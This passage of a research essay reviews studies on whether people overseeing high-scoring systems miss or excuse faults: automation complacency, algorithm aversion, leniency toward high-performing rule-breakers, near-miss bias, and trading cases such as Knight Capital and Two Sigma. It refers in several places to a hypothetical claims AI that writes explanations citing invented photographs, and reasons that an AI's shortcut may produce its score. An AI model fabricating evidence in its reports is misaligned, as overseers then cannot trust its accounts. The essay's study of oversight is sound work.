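The recruiter can go by this chance or study the application at a cost C, which in the model always reveals the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1, studying the application is worth 1 − C, and deciding without studying it is worth the probability that the decision is right. The recruiter therefore studies only candidates whose chance of being good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise system moves more candidates out of this range, so the recruiter decides on them without reading their applications and gets some of those decisions wrong.

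Suppose half the candidates are good and studying an application costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. The formulas then give these results.

| Accuracy of the AI system alone | Applications the recruiter does not study | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no information) | None | None |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 84% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

Errors rise as the system's accuracy increases to about 85 percent, then fall. The recruiter in this model judges the system correctly and always benefits from a more precise one, because the saved effort outweighs the lost accuracy. The employer loses out because it cares about accuracy and does not share the recruiter's effort. Paying recruiters more for correct decisions should therefore reduce the problem, since the reward would be larger relative to the effort of studying.

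The weak point of Dell'Acqua's model is its assumption that studying an application always reveals the truth, which is why the model predicts perfect decisions when the system is useless. Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would remain if human judgment were good but not perfect. But if people are less accurate than the system even when they try hard, more effort may not help much, and they may override good recommendations.

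### The experiment on 181 recruiters

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes people's mathematics scores, so he could tell whether each decision was right. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

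Dell'Acqua randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of about 45. One group worked without AI. The other three received recommendations that were right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always, and he told them roughly how accurate their system was. Everyone judged the first four applications alone, and the three AI groups received recommendations for the next eight. The recruiters learned whether they had been right after each of these 12 decisions. Only the last 32 applications, which came without feedback, counted in the main results. Dell'Acqua also excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

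The table adds his estimated effects to the average for the group without AI. The 10-point score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| Group | Correct decisions | 10-point score | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% accurate AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% accurate AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
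| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the weaker system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference far too large to put down to chance. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how many parts of the applications recruiters clicked on, but those with the weaker system did not click on significantly more.

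The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the two imperfect systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the 10-point score, the group with the weaker system was ahead by about 0.2 points (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on what else the analysis controlled for). The conclusion that a worse AI system makes a better team depends on the 10-point score.

The paper's title suggests that a good system makes people less careful than they would be alone, but the times do not show this. Recruiters with the 85 percent system took about as long over each application as recruiters with no AI. The weaker system seems to have made people slow down, perhaps because they had to work out when to disagree with it. The lack of similar extra care with the better system is still a problem for a company that counts on people to catch its errors.

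### Collins's reply and later tests

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) disputes the interpretation of these results. He points out that recruiters were about equally accurate with the weaker system, the better one or neither. If they had always followed the better system, they would have been right 85 percent of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. He thinks the sensible response is to take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

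Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in the number. Dell'Acqua told one group that its system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes," and the other that its system had performed "well" and made "some mistakes." Either the numbers or the words could have caused the difference in behavior, and Collins suspects the words. If he is right, a company could keep its better system and describe it more modestly. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more hopeful about the difference in time.

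Collins is right that following the better system would have produced more correct decisions. His advice fits work where every decision has a right answer and the system's accuracy measures everything the employer cares about. The insurer's reviewer was looking for problems that the agreement rate did not measure. Without that reviewer, the agreement rate would still have been 97 percent, but nobody would have discovered the invented photographs.

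Dell'Acqua's paper was still unpublished when Collins wrote in December 2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) still cited the 2022 version in an August 2026 revision of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their own experiment tests the same mechanism but is not a replication. They paid people online to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI system's estimate of the probability that each was true. If precise estimates made people lazy enough, hiding some of the precision would increase the number of correct answers.

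People put in less effort when the system was confident, but the effect was too small to cancel the benefit of better information, and showing people the full estimate worked best. People also gave the system too little weight, and would have been right more often if they had followed it when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this underweighting almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. The most accurate arrangement used the system's answers where it was confident and left the other cases to people. The experiment used GPT-4o. When the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, the best division of labor was barely more accurate than the model alone.

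*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compares how people respond to advice from more and less reliable automation. People accepted correct advice more often when it came from the more reliable automation (93 percent, compared with 88 percent). Reliability had no significant overall effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. But among people whose automation displayed the most information about its advice, those with the more reliable version rejected somewhat less of the wrong advice.

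These experiments give fairly good evidence that people put in less effort when a machine seems better. They give only weak evidence that people then catch fewer of its errors, and little reason to think that the harm from missing more errors outweighs the gain from better advice on ordinary cases. But ordinary cases dominate all the averages in these experiments, so scoring all errors alike will tend to favor the better machine even if its rare errors are the ones that matter.

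### Telling good advice from bad

Several recent experiments separate two things that an accuracy score combines: how well people can tell right advice from wrong, and how ready they are to accept advice of either kind. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, do this with signal detection theory, a standard way to describe decisions under uncertainty. Suppose people have to say whether something is present. H is the share of cases in which they correctly say yes, and F is the share in which they say yes although nothing is there. Then

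d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The first quantity, d′, is a person's ability to tell the two situations apart. The second, c, is the amount of evidence they require before saying yes. Someone who starts saying yes more readily will have more hits and more false alarms, so c falls even if d′ stays the same.

Benk and Miller showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Three groups received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, with or without further explanation. A fourth group could explore the evidence with AI help but received no recommendation, and a fifth worked alone. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d′. But the three groups that received recommendations required less evidence to say the theme was present than people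 working alone did, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as people working alone. People who knew more about the task had higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, which may be too strong. People without AI help were very cautious, with a c of about 1.16, where zero means no lean either way. Recommendations moved them toward zero. In a criminal investigation, their example, the extra false alarms could do serious damage, but other tasks might benefit from the same shift. More generally, a company could introduce AI recommendations, see no change in its reviewers' accuracy, and still have changed how much evidence they require.

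*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) contains a similar warning about designing an interface around a single score. Participants received advice that was right 75 percent of the time. The advice came in four versions, ranging from a bare recommendation to a recommendation with a detailed breakdown and explanations.

| | Bare recommendation | Most detailed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
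| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

A designer who looked only at the bottom row would choose the most detailed version, although people using it caught fewer errors. The extra information made them follow the system more often but did not help them recognize its mistakes. Even the best group scored below the 75 percent it would have reached by always following the advice.

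Professional experience helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers used AI labels to make decisions about tutoring. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66 percent of the time and crowd workers 75.5 percent. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, so the wrong labels caused some, though not all, of these mistakes.

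People may also miss a machine's errors because the questions are too hard for them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions that tested knowledge, reading, fact-checking and the detection of deception. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even an attentive checker would have had little to correct.

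Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers on a subset of cases where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent overall, with a gain of 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. Seeing the model's answers did not make people measurably worse when it was wrong, but it did not reliably help them catch its mistakes. When a reviewer misses an error, more vigilance therefore might not have caught it.

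Reporting an error also takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables from company reports. Some participants had to correct any suggestion they flagged as wrong, and they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, which casts doubt on the idea that better pay for correct decisions will keep people alert. Attitude toward AI was the strongest predictor of performance. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while people who favored automation accepted too many.

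Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong. This is close to a matched comparison, since people would see the same later errors after a good or a bad start. But their main findings concern the extra work and people's attitudes, not the system's early record. They cite a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

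### When people see the machine fail

Other research suggests that people are too hard on machines. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe earlier findings that people stop using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*, and Beck and colleagues note that it occurs even when the algorithm outperforms people overall.

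Anthis and colleagues had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it got right. Bids averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

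These participants responded only slightly to the tool's record. Someone indifferent to risk who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have paid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The actual bids were all lower, and they fell by 6 cents rather than 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Still, they did not blindly trust the tool when it succeeded 90 percent of the time or abandon it when it succeeded 50 percent of the time.

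In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help also erred on the side of distrust. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped them, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7 percent of the cases where they started with the right answer. However, the rate of switching to a wrong answer rose above 10 percent when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

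Algorithm aversion and complacency can both be real, because aversion depends on people noticing an error. Skitka's students could hardly lose faith in the aid over an event that both they and the aid had missed. A system whose faults are hard to see may therefore keep people's trust much longer than one that makes obvious mistakes. But the memo about the photographs made eleven errors obvious, and this research suggests that the head of claims might overreact to them. Evidence that people overlook an accurate machine's errors is not evidence that they will excuse those errors once they know about them.

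A September 2026 experiment by Mao and colleagues found that showing people an assistant's extra functions did not reliably increase their trust in it. Adding a short explanation of the assistant's output did not reliably make it seem more intelligent either. Yet participants who thought the assistant more versatile also tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent tended to see it as more able, principled and well-meaning. Researchers with only survey data could easily have mistaken this pattern for a halo effect caused by the extra functions. Participants saw the assistant only briefly and it had no track record, so months of good results might still have an effect that a list of functions does not.

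### From one checker to an organization

Nearly all these experiments test whether people catch an error placed in front of them. They are therefore evidence mainly about the route in which nobody looks, and only over short periods. The cockpit participants worked for two hours in total, the recruiters for about one, and the people judging word themes for a median of 35 minutes. Over months, a reviewer might grow more complacent or learn where the system tends to fail.

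The machines also failed far more often than many working systems do. The two imperfect recruiting systems were wrong on 15 and 25 percent of applications, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events. The insurer's reviewer found about one bad decision in every 36, and serious faults can be much rarer. People generally find rare events harder to spot, so people checking working systems may miss a larger share of errors than the participants in these experiments did.

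The larger gap is that no participant faced a backlog that the system had cleared, or a superior who had staked their career on the system. The head of claims also already knew about the photographs, and testing a decision made with that knowledge requires a matched comparison.

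## Experiments on how people judge misconduct and near misses when results are good

The closest research to a matched comparison is on human employees. Participants in these studies know that an employee has broken the rules, just as the head of claims knew about the photographs. Researchers test whether participants go easier on rule-breakers who do their jobs well. Other experiments test how people react to near misses.

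### Unethical employees who perform well

Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, studied ostracism at work, where colleagues ignore or exclude someone. They ran three field studies with 1,040 people, including more than 300 supervisor-employee pairs, according to Eckert (2016) in *Supervisors, coworkers tolerate unethical behavior when production is good*. Colleagues tended to ostracize employees who behaved unethically, but less so if they performed well. The result did not depend on gender or on how much the organization emphasized ethics.

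These studies surveyed real workplaces, so they did not assign performance at random. High performers may also be more senior or better connected, and colleagues may have other reasons to stay on good terms with them. Quade and colleagues explain the difference partly through conflict. In The Irish Times' *Wake-up Call*, Greenbaum and Quade write that low performers tend to frustrate their coworkers, whereas unethical high performers at least get the job done. Some of the difference may therefore come from extra hostility toward low performers rather than forgiveness of high performers. Ostracism is also a poor proxy for an investigation, since people can report a colleague without ostracizing them.

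Good performance does not always soften people's reactions to misconduct. Keller Center's *The Risks of Ethical Behavior* describes research on employees who consider themselves more ethical than a coworker. The coworker's conduct bothers them less if they outperform that person and more if that person outperforms them. If the same is true of machines, an adjuster whom the claims system outperforms may be among the people most willing to report its faults, while a manager who takes credit for the system would not have that motive.

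Supervisors matter more than coworkers here because they can decide to act. In *Performance matters*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2021) surveyed doctors at several points in time, then ran an experiment with a more diverse sample that varied an employee's unethical behavior in a written scenario. Supervisors generally had a low opinion of unethical employees but were more willing to accept one who performed well. The proposed mechanism is *moral disengagement*, in which people persuade themselves that their usual moral standards don't apply, for example because the harm was small or the cause was good.

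Moral disengagement falls somewhere between explaining a fault away and accepting it for the sake of results. The supervisor knows the employee did it but stops seeing it as seriously wrong. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a manager who agrees that the system invents photographs but decides that the written reasons are a formality.

### Two experiments on star employees who steal

*Star Employee Occupational Fraud* (Justice, Cohen and Hermanson, 2018) comes closer to a matched comparison. Earlier experiments found that sales managers were more lenient with top salespeople who behaved unethically to make a sale. The company gains from such behavior, at least at first, so Justice and colleagues studied theft from the company instead.

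The first experiment had 119 participants, all with a degree and at least a year of management experience. Each participant played an operations manager at a printing company who discovers that a team leader named Chris has bought jewelry with a company credit card. Chris was either a star employee or an average one, and the jewelry cost either $500 or $5,000. Participants rated how severe the discipline would be, from doing nothing (0) to firing Chris (100), and how likely managers would be to tolerate the violation.

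The second experiment asked 108 other managers about Terry, a warehouse manager who had charged a personal car repair to the company. Every version described Terry as an average employee. A star employee had done the same thing earlier, and the chief executive had ordered the star's manager either to discipline the star or to overlook the offense, depending on the version.

| Situation | Whose response | Discipline (0–100) | Tolerance (0–100) |
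| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chris is a star employee | Most managers | 69 | 31 |
| Chris is an average employee | Most managers | 78 | 20 |
| Company let the earlier star off | Participant's own | 48 | 45 |
| Company disciplined the earlier star | Participant's own | 73 | 24 |

In the first experiment, star status lowered the expected discipline by 9 points, while reducing the cost of the jewelry from $5,000 to $500 lowered it by 11. The statistical effect of star status was small on both scales (Cohen's f of 0.24 and 0.22, where 0.25 marks the start of a medium effect). Justice and colleagues had predicted that stars would lose their advantage when the theft was large, but they found no sign of this. With about 30 people in each of the four versions, they could easily have missed it.

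The main weakness is that these answers describe what participants thought "most managers" they had worked with would do. When participants said what they would do themselves, star status made no significant difference. Justice and colleagues suspect that people wanted to look principled, noting that participants claimed to be stricter than other managers only when Chris was a star. That interpretation is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if participants did apply one standard and believed, rightly or wrongly, that other managers did not. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that managers expect other managers to be lenient with stars than that managers actually are lenient with them.

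The proposed mechanism is that managers weigh pros and cons. In the scenario, the star's work had substantially increased the manager's bonus for five years, while the average employee's work had not contributed directly to it. This is realistic, but it means a manager might protect Chris for strong performance or for the extra income. AI systems can differ in the same two ways, since their results may or may not affect the pay of the person who reads the memo.

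The effect in the second experiment was much larger. Participants chose discipline 25 points milder for Terry if the company had let the star off (Cohen's f of 0.56). The effect on tolerance was less certain, because it disappeared when Justice and colleagues used the answers about most managers instead of participants' own. Each experiment therefore relies on a different question, although Justice and colleagues gave a reason for each choice. The result shows that a precedent matters, but the earlier offender was always a star, and an average employee who got away with it might have set the same precedent.

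For a company with many AI systems, the finding about precedent may matter more. A manager who excuses fabricated evidence in the best system will find it harder to object to the same fault in a worse one. Vaughan described the normalization of deviance within one NASA program over many flights, but here it would spread from one system to another.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

The studies of misconduct vary the overall quality of a person's work. Outcome bias can arise from a single decision with a known result, even without a track record. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in a 1988 experiment, which Aiyer and colleagues later repeated.

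*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated a version of the experiment with 2,058 American adults as part of a much larger survey. Participants rated a physician's decision to operate after reading that the operation had succeeded or failed. In this version, the successful operation was also the riskier one, so the decision to perform it was worse if everything else was equal. Participants still rated that decision more favorably. The result was the same when they answered again about a month later. This shows that the bias is stable, but it is not an independent replication because the participants were the same.

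An outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind if it reveals something about the risks. Here, participants already knew the risks from the description, so they learned very little more from one patient's survival. But nobody had told the head of claims how often the system invented evidence or how much harm that could do, so eleven reasonable payouts were weak but real evidence that the harm was limited so far.

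### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, applied the same idea to organizations that run dangerous missions. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager similarly whether the mission succeeded or escaped failure by chance, and both ratings differed significantly from those given when the mission failed.

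Further experiments tested how near misses affect people's decisions. In a computer exercise, participants planned each day's operations and could look up estimates of damage to their vehicle's wheels. Everyone saw data about past failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group an additional paragraph about near misses. People who read it chose a riskier option more often than people who did not.

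One explanation is that people learned something from the near misses. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of failure on each mission is either 10 or 40 percent and considers both equally likely, for an average of 25 percent. One mission without a failure should lower that average to 22 percent, which gives the manager reason to worry only slightly less. Details of how close the mission came to failing could raise the estimate again.

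Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that it did not account for their results. People felt safer after hearing about near misses, but they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. *Close encounters*, a later article by Dillon for people who work on disaster preparedness, suggests that people feel safer because memories of having escaped harm change how dangerous the consequences seem.

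This makes a matched comparison harder to interpret. If some people leave a high-scoring system running even though they think a fault is just as likely as other people do, it may be because the fault feels less threatening to them, rather than because they accept it for the sake of results.

PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about fictional colleagues who took off in questionable weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots treated close calls much like flights that ended safely. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk professionals and the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss, so expertise in risk does not seem to remove the effect.

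### When a near miss works as a warning

Near misses can also make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

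Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found a similar contrast in responses to a hurricane threat. People who read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past. Those who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences did not show this drop. General willingness to take risks was the same in all groups, but people who read about the harmless near miss were more optimistic, which helped explain their choices.

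The reviewer could describe the same facts in two ways in the insurer's memo. One is that the reviewer found eleven odd explanations and that all the payouts were about right. The other is that the system paid eleven claims based on evidence that does not exist, and that only luck kept the amounts reasonable. The experiments suggest that the second description would lead to more caution, but they don't establish how much caution is warranted. A reviewer who wrote every memo the second way could frighten managers into many pointless investigations.

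Evidence from real hazards is more mixed than the experiments. *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had prepared for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about evacuating. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compares residents' attitudes before and after a real fire. Afterward, residents thought the risk had fallen, but they also planned to take more precautions. Both responses may have been sensible, since a fire burns away fuel and also shows people what could happen to their homes. However, people may not carry out their plans, and, unlike burned fuel, a system fault is still there after someone dismisses it.

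### The step from people and hurricanes to AI systems

Neither the misconduct studies nor the near-miss studies test how people judge a high-scoring system with a technical fault. Studies of star employees compare good performers with ordinary ones, but the problem is a moral offense. Near-miss experiments involve technical hazards like the ones AI systems can create, but they vary how a few past episodes ended rather than how well something performs over months.

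Employee misconduct is a moral offense, while an AI system's error is a fault, and this difference could make managers either more or less lenient toward the system. Managers discipline employees partly out of fairness to the rest of the staff, and they feel they fail in that duty when they let a star off. They have no such duty to other software when a claims system makes an error, which might make leniency easier. On the other hand, managers may be lenient with a star employee because the employee could take offense, complain or leave for a competitor. A machine cannot resign, so managers have less reason to be lenient with it, although switching it off may bring back the same backlog that a star's departure would.

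A team leader who steals jewelry may still run an excellent team, so a manager can reasonably separate the theft from the results. With an AI system, the anomaly may come from the same shortcut that produced the score. Such a system is more like a salesperson who lies to customers. The older experiments on salespeople may therefore be a better guide to AI, because the misconduct in them produced some of the results that managers were protecting. Excusing that kind of misconduct is also a worse mistake, because the results are less valuable than they seem.

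Written scenarios also put little or no money at stake. The experiments partly addressed this: Justice and colleagues told participants about the effect on the manager's bonus, and in at least one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments the instructions described payoffs to the students. But participants don't receive the bonus described in a story. Real money would probably make managers more willing to accept a fault in a profitable system, while the fear of blame for a later disaster would make them less willing. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger, and it probably depends on how soon the money and the blame would arrive.

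In an organization, several people can also respond to the same report. Suppose five people read the memo, and a high score lowers each person's chance of wanting an investigation from 50 to 30 percent. If any one of them can start an investigation, the chance of getting one falls from 97 to 83 percent. If a majority must agree, it falls from 50 to 16 percent. The same individual bias reduces the chance of an investigation far more under majority rule, which makes investigations less likely even without the bias.

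That calculation assumes that the five people decide independently. In practice they see the same score, talk to each other and notice what the most senior person thinks. Dillon raises the related question of which view a group would adopt after discussion if some members remembered a near miss as a harmless escape and others remembered how close it came to disaster. That question still needs research.

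### The missing experiment

None of these studies, and none of the experiments on people who check machines, showed one group a known anomaly in a high-scoring AI system and another group the same anomaly in a low-scoring one. The claim that good scores lead managers to excuse a known fault therefore rests on an analogy with how people judge employees and near misses.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether people excuse an AI system more or less readily than a person with the same record. It could build on the matched comparison outlined earlier, in which claims managers read the same memo but are told that the agreement rate was either 97 or 80 percent. In each group, some managers would read that an AI system made the decisions, and others that a human adjuster did.

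To find out whether any leniency is excessive, the experimenters could tell some participants that earlier audits found invented evidence equally often at both levels of agreement. The score would then be no guide to how likely invented evidence is, so a lower estimate from the 97 percent group would be a mistake. Other participants should read the memo without this sentence, because it might also make people more suspicious.

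Participants should have something to lose. Each could start with $10 and choose whether to spend $2 on an investigation. If they declined and the fault turned out to be real, they would lose $8. A participant trying to keep the most money on average would pay for the investigation whenever they thought the chance of a real fault was above 25 percent. The experimenters would also ask how likely the fault is, how much harm it could do and how worrying it feels. The answers would help separate participants who accept the risk from those who just feel safe.

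The study would need more participants than the one on star employees. If the score had as much influence as star status did on expected discipline, about 70 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. But small effects often shrink when researchers repeat a study, and an effect half as large would take about 280 people per group to detect with the same probability. Testing whether the effect differs between machines and people would take even more.

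Simulating the managers with a language model would be cheaper, but it could miss the effect the experiment is designed to detect. Toubia and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, to build a "digital twin" of each participant from that person's other answers. All the twins approved of the physician's decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure. A newer model might imitate people better, but researchers would need results from real managers to know.

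## Algorithmic trading: what regulators' case records show

Trading firms are a good place to look for discounting of warning signs outside the laboratory. They measure their systems' performance in money, often daily, and staff pay depends on the results. After a disaster, regulators can demand internal messages that a company would never publish, so their orders and reports can show who knew about a fault and when. However, the investigators chose these cases because of the harm and already knew how they ended.

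### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the event in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

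The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 its engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

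| Time | What happened | Who was in a position to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From July 27, 2012 | A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers | Nobody else, because Knight did not require a second person to check |
| August 1, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | An internal system sent 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" | A group of Knight staff, who did not usually read such messages |
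| 9:30 a.m., when the market opened | The eighth server began sending orders without stopping | Senior staff, who saw large positions building up in one account |
| During the next 45 minutes | Engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then developed the same fault | The technology team, who were looking for the cause while the system kept trading |

By the end, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

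The emails, the best-known part of the case, fit the route in which nobody looks at the warnings. Staff ignored them because Knight had not designed them as alerts, and would probably have left them unread even if SMARS had been the worst system in the company. The SEC found no sign that anyone at Knight had weighed the emails, so this does not look like discounting.

Nobody had turned these messages into proper alerts, perhaps because of years of smooth operation, but Knight's weak controls are a simpler explanation. The company had no written procedures for installing code in SMARS, although other groups there did, and it did not adequately compare the orders leaving SMARS with those going in. It's also easy to overrate the emails in hindsight. How much the 97 emails stood out depends on how many similar ones arrived on an ordinary morning, which the SEC does not report.

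Staff did investigate once the market opened. The account where the positions were building up had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or give automatic warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They knew something was wrong and were trying to fix it, rather than explaining it away or accepting it, but they had no rule about when to disconnect the system.

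Knight's history offers only slightly more support for the idea that success led to neglect. Power Peg had not been running during its nine years without trouble, so those years were no evidence that it was safe. It had zero clean runs to count under the rule of three. A manager reassured by the router's overall record would have been relying on tests of different code.

Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote real prices, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made several changes to that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't examine whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems. Knight failed to learn from a bad result, so good performance can hardly explain why it overlooked this warning.

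Knight's review of its own controls was the closest thing to false reassurance. Compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Eight senior employees later signed statements for the chief executive, and all believed that Knight was following the rules. Good results for the existing controls may have made the missing ones harder to notice, but those results did not measure trading performance.

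### Two Sigma and a weakness left open for four years

The case of Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to predict prices, is harder to classify. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that employees had recognized weaknesses in the firm's trading models by March 2019, but that the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. The weaknesses let employees change models that were already guiding trades with clients' money. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

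The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, a Two Sigma employee, used this access to secretly change at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly presented their forecasts as unique when the models were effectively copying others at the firm. Wu was a fugitive when US authorities announced the allegations in September 2025.

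A model that copies another can do damage without lowering its own score. Suppose a firm has three independent models, each of which correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall 60 percent of the time. If the firm follows the majority, it will be right 64.8 percent of the time. Now suppose the third model starts copying the first. Its own score stays at 60 percent, but the first and third models now always vote the same way, so they decide every majority and the firm is right only 60 percent of the time. Someone has to compare the models with each other to find the fault.

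The alleged changes made Two Sigma buy and sell in different amounts and concentrations than it intended. According to the SEC, this harmed certain clients by at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Other funds did better than they otherwise would have. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that these funds, which mostly held executives' and employees' money, had gained about $450 million. On those figures, someone who looked only at the firm's total profit would have seen an improvement.

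Wu also did well. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York alleges that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. He received about $23 million in year-end pay, which prosecutors say the scheme inflated. If the allegations are true, the misconduct produced some of the good results the firm rewarded him for. Similarly, an insurer's system may match the adjusters because it copies the contractor's estimate.

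The weakness and the changes went unheeded in different ways. Employees knew about the weakness for more than two and a half years before the alleged changes began, so a failure to look for problems cannot explain why it stayed open. Either people with authority accepted the risk or the concern never reached someone who would act on it. Deciding which happened would require evidence of what senior managers knew and why they waited. Putting off repairs because the models were earning good returns would be discounting, while putting them off because repairs would slow down the modelers, or because no team was responsible, would be ordinary neglect. The published accounts of the case against Wu do not suggest that good returns caused the delay.

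The changes allegedly continued for about 21 months, which suggests that nobody was checking for them. Prosecutors say that when Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide what he had done. The firm fired him in 2024.

The Two Sigma case is also the closest these records come to showing a company stop a profitable fault. Two Sigma stopped the changes and repaid the clients who had lost money, even though other funds had reportedly gained far more. But it owed a duty to those clients and faced an SEC investigation, so we can't infer from its response what a firm would do about an anomaly that made money for everyone.

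A faulty program that happened to be making money could run for a long time if the only automatic stop depended on losses. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but they responded to limits on profit and loss. A limit on the size of orders or positions would stop a faulty program whether it was making or losing money.

### JPMorgan's traders and the new risk model

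JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. People made these trades, not an algorithm, but the case is relevant because the traders had recently made large profits and the bank relied on mathematical models to measure their risk. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in a March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

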